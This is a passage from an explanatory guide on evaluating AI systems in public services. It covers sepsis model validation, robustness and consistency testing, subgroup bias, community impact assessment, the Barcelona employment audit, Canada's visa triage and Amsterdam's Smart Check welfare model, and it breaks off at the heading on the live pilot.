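The developer can set aside data from one place or period and test the model on it. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients* does this with 1,782 patients in Dhaka, leaving out each of four hospitals in turn. The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUROC fell from 0.769 on the full data to 0.753 on the hospitals left out.

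Drops in performance are often larger. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review, found drops of nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data. Only a third of the studies it covered had tested on outside data.

The best-documented case in use is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the first version after its release in 2018. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites an outside test of that version on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which its AUROC was only 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

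Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set the cutoff at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
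| Cutoff needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| False discovery rate | 87% | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but a patient without sepsis was about four times as likely to set off an alert in Michigan as at MetroHealth. These differences remained even though each site had already tuned the model on its own past patients. The cutoffs don't transfer between sites either. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its false discovery rate was worse than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

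The last row of the table comes from hospital procedure. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. A hospital could probably improve that figure by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model.

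Good ranking alone isn't enough to approve a system, as the child-welfare model showed. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* describes a 2019 competition in which the AUROC of sepsis models fell only slightly at a new hospital. But on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, the models scored lower there than they would have by making no predictions.

For the welfare office, the simplest version of this check is to train the model on applications up to 2024 and test it on those from 2025. A pass shows that the model still performed well enough after whatever changed between those periods. It is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a recession or under a new benefit rule, which is one reason to keep checking for drift after launch.

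### Corrupted inputs and rewordings

An assessor can also create the changes artificially. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 language models two sets of tasks, one for a general assistant and one for customer service. They made software tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed date formats and field names, and reworded each instruction in five ways. A rewording might replace "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". They scored each model by dividing its accuracy after each kind of change by its original accuracy, capping the result at 1. Most models scored near the maximum on faults and format changes, but their scores on rewordings differed widely.

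The ratio of accuracies can hide many changed results. If a system gets 90 of 100 files right both before and after the change, the ratio is 1, even if ten files went from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. Counting the files whose result changed avoids this problem. It also works without the correct answers, which the welfare office often lacks. However, a system that gives the same wrong result for every wording of a file still passes.

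The changes must be realistic and keep the correct answer the same. Rabanser and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write their rewordings, which is quick, but a model's informal English may be tidier than what applicants send. For a dialect, the assessor should ask its speakers to write the text and have someone check that the facts haven't changed. Even the order of options can matter. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), reversing the order of answers to a survey question about politics lowered the share of people choosing one of them by 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal shifted the answers of a Mistral model by 10.6 points and those of an OpenAI model by 0.3.

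Passing these tests shows only that the system can handle the kinds and amounts of damage the assessor tried. For example, a system that works with one blank field may fail with three.

### Repeated runs and Humanity's First Exam

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so two applicants with identical files could get different results. Average scores can hide this inconsistency. When *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) repeated a test five times, each model's average moved by at most 1.6 percentage points. But *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) gave older chatbots a Japanese dietitians' exam ten times, and the highest scorer answered only 10% of the questions correctly all ten times. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right on each attempt,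 its average will stay close to 80%, but it will get only about 33% of the questions right all five times in a five-run test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models with both repeated and reworded questions. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

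The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed 85.8% of families on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

Astra's two figures also show how its errors are distributed. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would have passed 0.978<sup>16</sup>, or 70%, of families. If it had answered every question wrong in a few families and every question right in the rest, it would have passed 97.8%. The actual figure lies between these, so its errors partly cluster on certain questions. This clustering means that some of an office's applicants face a far higher risk of a wrong answer than the average suggests.

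The gap between single tries and consistent success on the exam is good evidence that a one-shot score overstates reliability. The exam doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in testing. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, since human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt and might well fail many families under the same rule. The results matter for an office whose system reads photographed payslips, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

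Evaluators have to report consistency alongside accuracy, since a model that always fails is perfectly consistent. Consistency also doesn't prove that a model's answers make sense. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, a model called Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, yet contradicted itself on about 21% of personality questions that came in opposing pairs.

### How many tests rule out a rare failure

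Suppose the office runs 300 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

If the office runs 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. In a city with 20,000 claimants, that would be 200 families. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so the office needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

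The tests are often not independent. If the 300 consist of 75 files in four wordings each, and the wordings of a file tend to succeed or fail together, the office has learned little more than it would from 75 tests. The limit is then nearly 4%. When nothing fails, the office can't tell from the results how closely the wordings are linked, so counting files is the cautious choice. Kelly and colleagues handled the same problem by treating each family as a unit when they computed confidence intervals, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

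The sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, which produced a median of 93 scores per patient in Michigan. Its measured performance can depend on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations and found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 using every score. The first figure suits a hospital choosing whom to put on a watch list, and the second is closer to what a nurse faces at each alert.

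If developers fix each failure and rerun the same 300 files until the system passes them all, the result shows only that the fixes worked on those files. Bounding the failure rate requires new cases, drawn at random from the kind of applications the office will receive.

### Errors that pass from one component to the next

The welfare system may be a chain in which one program reads the payslip, another summarises the file, a third scores it and a caseworker decides. If each of the four steps is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain is right 92% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a caseworker may notice an extra zero in a cleaner's salary. It could also be lower, because the developer probably tested the scoring model on clean data, but in use the model receives the document reader's mistakes. This is a distribution shift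 inside the system.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second classifies the case as a crisis, and a third writes a therapeutic reply. The employer ends up receiving a formal report about a moment of stress. Each component might pass its own test, since the messages are real and the crisis classification is defensible.

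Testing the whole application would expose a bad outcome but not its cause. The office therefore needs to test each component as well as the whole application, and record what each component passes on. The assessor can plant a known error at the start, such as a misread income, and count how often it reaches the decision. A pass applies only to the version tested, so replacing the document reader is a reason to repeat the test.

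Caseworkers should take part in robustness tests. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares language models with clinicians, found that replacing a patient's description with a model-written summary changed the clinicians' treatment decisions but not the models'. An assessor who tested only the models would have missed this effect.

### When a shift harms only one group

Suppose the welfare office starts accepting phone photos of documents. Of its 1,000 applicants, 800 are under 65 and 200 are older, and 90% of the applications in each group are correct. The system wrongly flagged 10% of the correct applications in each group on last year's paper forms. Older applicants' photos are blurrier, and their false positive rate rises to 25%, while the younger group's stays at 10%.

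| | Correct applications | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 720 | 72 (10%) | 72 (10%) |
| 65 and over | 180 | 18 (10%) | 45 (25%) |
| Everyone | 900 | 90 (10%) | 117 (13%) |

A bias test on last year's forms would show equal error rates, and the overall 13% would pass a robustness test with a limit of 15%. The office would find the problem only if it ran the photo test separately for each group. It could then let people bring paper documents, or have staff check unreadable photos before the system scores them.

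A bias test that changes only a person's apparent group also tests robustness. *The MedPerturb Dataset* includes gender changes in cases where gender should not affect treatment, and the language models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did. Comparing models with clinicians is useful because human judgment varies too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also compares the two. With gender removed from the cases, physicians averaged 83.5% accuracy and five language models averaged between 55.4% and 82.8%. To judge robustness, an assessor would compare each figure with the same rater's accuracy on the unaltered cases.

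Using a model at a new site doesn't always create a performance gap between patient groups. Wong and colleagues broke down the sepsis model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance mostly varied with each group's sepsis rate. But they compared AUROCs and typical scores, which can be similar across groups even when one group gets more false alarms at the cutoff in use. A hospital adopting the model should compare the groups' false positive and false negative rates at its own cutoff, with enough patients in each group for a reliable comparison.

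## Assessing effects on specific communities

The welfare office's system could pass every bias and robustness test and still leave one community worse off. Those tests assess only the score, but what happens to a family also depends on the letters the office sends, how far caseworkers trust the score and what the family does next. Some families will give up when the office asks for six documents in ten days. Others will never apply, because they saw a neighbour's payments stop. A confusion matrix can't show how many families were deterred in this way, because it counts only people who applied.

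Staff can also change a system's effects considerably. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites an independent analysis which found that the score alone produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9% by using their own judgement. A test of the model alone would therefore have overstated the disparity in actual decisions. An assessor should still report both figures, because the larger one would matter if a manager later told staff to follow the score. Discretion can also make a disparity worse, for example if caseworkers mostly overrule high scores for applicants who argue well on the phone.

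### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers and illustrates them with misinformation. A capability evaluation tests the system or its components on their own, for example by measuring how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. A human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system, including whether they believe the errors. A systemic impact evaluation covers effects on the society, economy or environment around the system, and might measure whether people come to trust shared sources of news less.

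Weidinger and colleagues wrote the framework for generative AI but think it may suit other systems too. If the welfare office uses a language model to summarise files, the office could count the summaries that omit a fact in the applicant's favour (capability). It could also observe how often caseworkers open the full file and catch the omission (human interaction), and check whether fewer eligible people apply the following year (systemic impact). It can run these checks in any order.

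When Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of in October 2023, few covered human interaction or systemic impact. The count is three years old, but part of the reason for the imbalance is lasting. A developer can rerun a capability test in an afternoon. But if welfare applications fall after an office adopts an AI system, the office might need several years of data, or a similar city without the system for comparison, to tell whether the system or a better job market caused the drop.

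### Who decides what counts as an impact

The layers help an assessor decide where to look, but someone still has to choose which effects to measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that this choice partly determines what the impacts are. In their account, a harm is something people suffer, and an impact is a measurement that stands in for it. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much more polluted a river will be with a project than without it. The harm is that a child gets ill or a family can no longer swim there, and the assessor may never measure either.

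A harm becomes an impact only when people agree on a way to describe it and someone has to answer for it. Metcalf and colleagues call this co-construction, because the way people measure impacts and the way they assign accountability shape each other. They treat the harms as real, and worry that organisations will choose impacts that are easy to count and then lose sight of the harms.

One of their examples is a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the company commissioned from the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility in 2018. Critics accused Facebook of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the standard list of human rights and recorded impacts such as the possibility that accounts inciting violence "may not be identified and removed". They didn't mention the refugee crisis in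 their report. The assessment did have some effect, since Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military after the assessment and public pressure.

Metcalf and colleagues also describe a circular problem they call the assessor's regress. An assessment is adequate if it detects the harms a system causes, but the organisation relies on the assessment to learn what those harms are. They think the solution is agreement among regulators, developers, outside researchers and affected communities, backed by a body that can demand changes. Agreement is a useful safeguard, but it shows only that the list of harms satisfies the people who took part. Evidence from outside the assessment, such as complaints, appeals and legal aid files, can also help the assessor notice harms the list omits.

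### From a complaint to an indicator

Suppose a volunteer interpreter tells the welfare office that people who don't speak the language well wait much longer for a decision. The office can test this complaint in five steps: identify the people affected, let them describe the harm, decide how to observe it, choose a comparison, and take the results back to them.

Some of the people affected are missing from the office's records. If 30% of eligible residents have a limited command of the language but only 20% of applicants do, some of them are probably giving up before they apply. The office could reach them through food banks, schools and legal aid centres. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests involving organisations that already act on people's behalf, but stresses that those subject to a system understand it in ways that others don't. An interpreter, for example,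 knows only the people who asked for help, so the office should also speak to applicants directly.

An open question such as "What happened after you applied?" works better than asking applicants whether the system is biased. They might describe a letter they couldn't read, a deadline they missed as a result, and money they had to borrow for rent. Their accounts won't cover every harm. Participants in the study by Alexander and colleagues tended to excuse stereotypes they believed, and people may likewise not complain about treatment they have come to expect.

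The office now needs a measurable outcome. It probably already reports waiting times, but if it measures them from the date a file is complete, it leaves out the weeks people spend working out which documents to send. An average over decided cases also leaves out everyone who gave up. The office can avoid both problems by measuring the share of applicants who have no decision six weeks after first applying. If it doesn't record language ability, it can use requests for interpreters or translated letters instead. This method misses people who rely on a bilingual child, and counting them as fluent will usually make the gap between fluent and less fluent applicants look smaller.

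The simplest comparison is with fluent applicants, before and after the office introduced the system. These figures are invented:

| No decision within six weeks | Year before the system | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Limited command of the language | 40 of 200 (20%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Fluent | 96 of 800 (12%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Everyone | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

The overall figure hardly changed, but the gap between the groups grew from 8 to 25 percentage points. That 17-point increase has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The system may still not be the cause. For example, the office could have cut its interpreters' hours in the same year.

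Suppose the system flagged 60 of the 200 applicants with limited command (30%) and 90 of the 800 fluent ones (11%). Of those flagged, 48 of the 60 with limited command had no decision within six weeks, compared with 36 of the 90 fluent applicants. People with limited command were therefore more likely to be investigated, and their investigations were more likely to run late. If the office flagged both groups at 11%, the 35% in the table would fall to about 23%. Halving the share of their investigations that run late would have the same effect, and the office could try to do that by translating its letters, without changing the model.

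The office then takes the results back to the people who complained, who may notice a mistake. For example, some applicants may have got a quick decision only because they withdrew a claim they were entitled to make. In *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, recommends that organisations publish their commitments and next steps along with the findings.

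LibTech India, whose work Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, has done this kind of measurement on a much larger scale. It analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment guarantee and documented delayed and rejected payments by caste. Workers had each faced these problems alone, and the figures made it possible to question the government about them.

### The Barcelona employment audit

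Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers through TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages, and the agency lacks important information at every one:

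| Stage | Who decides | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A vacancy arrives | Employer | A procedure for checking the requirements for bias |
| 2. An analyst takes the vacancy | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | A record of the terms |
| 4. The platform searches | Analyst and TalentClue | The matching logic, and a record of the filters used |
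| 5. The platform returns profiles | TalentClue | A record of who was left out |
| 6. The analyst makes a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting people |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the outcome |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, so an auditor who compared only the first and last stages would have reported no adverse impact. The shortlisting stage looked different:

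| Shortlisting comparison | Rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women and men, €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, over €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Women and men aged 46–55 | 10.4% and 13.3% | 0.77 |
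| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |
| Other EU and Spanish candidates | 5.80% and 10.27% | 0.565 |
| Non-EU and Spanish candidates | 6.48% and 10.27% | 0.631 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs but worse for full-time and better-paid ones. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The average minimum salary was also €1,147 lower for vacancies matched to women than for those matched to men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12, so the mix of sectors explains only part of the pay gap.

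Education might explain some of the rest. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher education about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Women held most of the higher qualifications, so if analysts tended to pass over people who seemed overqualified, this would disadvantage women even if no analyst considered anyone's sex.

The most striking result is that the records contain no one aged 55 or over, so this group has no impact ratio, although it makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the candidates with an official labour force survey. Older people may not have registered, or employers' requirements and analysts' searches may have excluded them, since TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex. Someone may also have removed their records while preparing the data. The agency could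 probably find out why they are missing by checking its original registrations and asking older job seekers what happened when they tried to use the service.

TalentClue gave neither the agency nor the auditors access to its matching and ranking methods, or to any tests of their fairness. Galdón-Clavell recommends making such access a condition of public contracts. Access would help explain the disparities, but not fully, because the agency's own analysts left no record of their search terms or reasons.

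The audit's data don't include candidates' skills, experience or detailed qualifications, so it can't show whether the men and women compared were equally suited to the jobs. It also can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Galdón-Clavell therefore treats the disparities as signs of risk and doesn't attribute them to any one component. The comparisons by national origin are even weaker because 14.5% of records don't include it and the audit could not control for language skills.

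In the audit, one candidate can appear in many records, so significance tests that treat the records as independent make the results look more certain than they are. The audit reports that 24% of records lack gender, which would leave about 378,000. It also reports more than 240,000 records each for men and women, or over 480,000 in total, so these figures can't describe the same data. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many records with higher rates. The ratio of 0.786 applies only to records with a known salary.

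The finding about non-binary candidates rests on 285 records, of which analysts shortlisted 10. None of the 285 reached an employer, but only about 1 in 200 records for Spanish candidates did. At that rate, there would be almost a one in four chance that none of 285 records reached an employer. The reassuring hiring figures are also weak evidence, because the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions.

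The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If the two groups' rates were evenly spaced around the overall rate, the impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. The impact ratio of 0.786 pools all five years, so it may not describe the system at the end of that period.

### Official and personal accounts of Canada's visa system

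An auditor can find the Barcelona disparities in records, but some effects are never recorded. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in the system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort temporary visa applications. It compared two official documents, the department's completed questionnaire and a peer review by the National Research Council, with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

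The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically decide that a routine applicant is eligible. It can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision. The department rated the system Level II, or moderate, on Canada's four-level scale, but rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency. They suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

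Das and colleagues collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration and used software to sort them into 42 groups by topic. Three groups, with about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with temporary visas. One person wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because of insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compared waiting times. One wrote that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and another had received a decision after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once was unsure whether to apply again before the birth or wait until the following year.

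Das and colleagues draw three contrasts from this material. Officials can inspect the decision tree, while applicants guess at the criteria from one another's refusals. The official documents describe uniform rules, while applicants believe that their nationality and travel history affect their treatment. The department treats the effects as small and reversible, although a visa that comes after a wedding or a birth is of little use. The last contrast fits the argument about co-construction, because the official assessment did not count waiting as a serious impact.

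The posts are good evidence of applicants' worries but weak evidence of what the system does. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and people with a refusal or a long delay have more reason to post. Officers made the refusals, and longer waits could be due to more applications. Das and colleagues had no waiting times from before the system was introduced, and the system might even have shortened waits for routine cases.

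They suspect that the gains go mainly to those routine cases. The department could check by publishing waiting times from before and after it introduced the system, broken down by country and complexity. If applicants with complex cases wait longer than before, "little to no impact" would be hard to defend. If every group waits less, the applicants' main complaint would be about the visa process as a whole, and changing the model would do little to help them.

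### Has participation changed any designs?

The Reddit users were not taking part in an assessment, and the department had no obligation to answer them. Formal participation is supposed to give affected people some influence. Under the demanding test in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), someone must be able to link a documented contribution to a change in the system or the rules around it. The paper also requires organisations to identify intermediaries as such, so that a charity's opinion isn't mistaken for that of the people it serves.

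In 2023, Amsterdam's computer vision team began developing a camera vehicle to scan the streets, which raised concerns about surveillance. *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (ECNL, 2025) describes how the city worked with residents in a pilot of ECNL's method for involving the public. According to *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (ECNL, 2025), the resulting image recognition service, known as "scan bikes", integrated citizens' feedback into its design. This is encouraging, but ECNL was testing its own method and has an interest in its success. An independent comparison of the plans before and after the meetings would be stronger evidence that residents changed the design.

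Many agencies in Los Angeles decided which homeless people to house first using a questionnaire that scored their vulnerability from 0 to 17. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that community members and researchers found that white people tended to score higher than others, and that the scores didn't accurately capture vulnerability. According to the California Policy Lab, one of the research groups involved, the city's homeless services then began a project to revise the tool with a community advisory board. The Central Valley Health Policy Institute (2025) reports that a board of people with experience of homelessness helped redesign a similar tool in California's Fresno and Madera counties.

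*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) examines a city that abandoned fixed risk scores. The city developed its approach with community organisations and incorporated their feedback, which may be why frontline workers supported it. The approach also placed a heavy burden on those workers, because they had to build enough trust with each person to learn the information a questionnaire would have collected. A participatory design can therefore shift burdens onto people who had less say in it.

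### Costs and the charge of tokenism

Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies have become good at recording participation without letting it limit what they do. They studied 22 documents about three American cases. In one, Allegheny County reported six community meetings about its child-welfare scoring tool, but the participants named in its documents were mostly officials, service providers and advocacy groups, and none was an affected family. The meetings dealt with questions such as whether the tool would collect new data, and the documents contain no response to the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

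In Detroit, the police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without public input. At council hearings in 2020, residents who opposed it argued that a majority-Black city should not use a racially biased technology, but the council extended the contract. In 2021 the council required a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, but it let them bypass this requirement in emergencies, which they define themselves. Tawana Petty, one of the main organisers of the opposition, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider this exhaustion a harm in its own right, which an assessment of the technology alone would miss.

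Oakland, California, gave residents more power. Its city council must consider the advice of a citizens' privacy commission before approving any surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made the difference:

- The law allowed for a refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
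- The agency had to justify the technology.
- The agency had to report on its use every year.

Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

Three cases can't show that participation always fails without legal power, and official documents may omit changes that staff made after a meeting. Pandey and Saxena accept that a single well-documented counterexample would refute their argument. Amsterdam's scan bikes might be a partial one, if the city can show that residents could hold it to account once the service was running. Still, Pandey and Saxena's criticism applies to a lot of official guidance. In *AI Public Participation and Engagement*, New York City's technology office (NYC OTI) tells city agencies to involve the public "where appropriate" and leaves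 each agency to decide when that is.

Participation also takes time and money. If the welfare office paid 20 applicants €25 an hour for four two-hour meetings, it would spend €4,000, plus the cost of interpreters and staff. That is affordable for a system that affects 1,000 families a year, but probably not for every minor software update. The applicants who come may be those who have free evenings and speak the language well. Meetings with 20 people also can't establish how common a problem is, so the office would still have to measure that.

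These burdens seem justified when people can still change the outcome. Participants help most by showing the office what to measure, as in the complaint about waiting times. A few meetings before the office signs a contract could save it from measuring the wrong thing for years. After the decision, the same meetings mostly use up people's time. If the office has already ruled out abandoning the system, it should say so in the invitation.

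Some participants will want no system at all, as a council of welfare recipients in Amsterdam did when the city proposed using a model to screen applications. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish such demands. The welfare office could list every request beside its response and, if it refused to drop the system, explain why.

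## Checking test results against live use in pilots and monitoring

In 2023 Amsterdam tried a welfare screening model on real applicants, although its council of welfare recipients had opposed the model. The city had already tested the model for bias and corrected the bias it found, and the correction worked on the test data. In live use the model wrongly flagged a different set of people, and the city stopped the trial that November. The case is unusually well documented because the city also measured its own caseworkers and let journalists examine the model.

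### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations, without bias against vulnerable groups. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

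The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. They used an explainable boosting machine, a method that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, because these could be a proxy for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

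Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes weaknesses in the training data. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases to be worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that "worth investigating" was partly a subjective judgement. The model therefore learned from data with a much higher share of suspicious cases than the population it would screen, and it may also have learned caseworkers' prejudices.

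The city measured fairness by the false positive share, which is the proportion of a whole group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are harmful, so the same proportion of each group should face them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it tends to make gaps look smaller when groups have different base rates. A group with many real errors has proportionally fewer honest members, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged at the same false positive share.

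The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But after six months the council stopped taking part, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead despite these objections. The low fraud rate raised a technical problem as well as a question of rights, since a model that looks for something rare will easily flag too many people.

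### The first test and the reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is a good way to begin, because mistakes cost only staff time. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
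| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The model was 1.7 times as likely to flag an honest non-Dutch applicant as an honest Dutch one, but the ratio was only 1.3 on the city's chosen measure. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags on them were more often mistaken. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

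Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate shows that 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants were honest. So about half of the applications behind these figures merited investigation, far more than the 7% that caseworkers usually flagged. The table is therefore good evidence of how the model treated the two groups relative to each other, but not of how many ordinary applicants it would flag.

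The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 files from each group, and staff judged 60 of the non-Western files and 40 of the Western ones to be worth investigating. The developers would count each of those 60 files as 0.83 of a file and each of the 40 as 1.25. Of the files not judged worth investigating, they would count the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25 each and the 60 Western ones as 0.83 each. Each group would then have a weighted total of 50 files worth investigating and 50 not. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the reweighting makes the model less likely to rely on features that mostly tell the groups apart.

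After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The city's tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as would be expected from how these measures are mathematically related. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at, also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

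The city then described the model in a public register entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, which lists three impact assessments. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better. The city last edited the entry in September 2025 and marked the system as out of use, but both claims remain.

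### The live pilot

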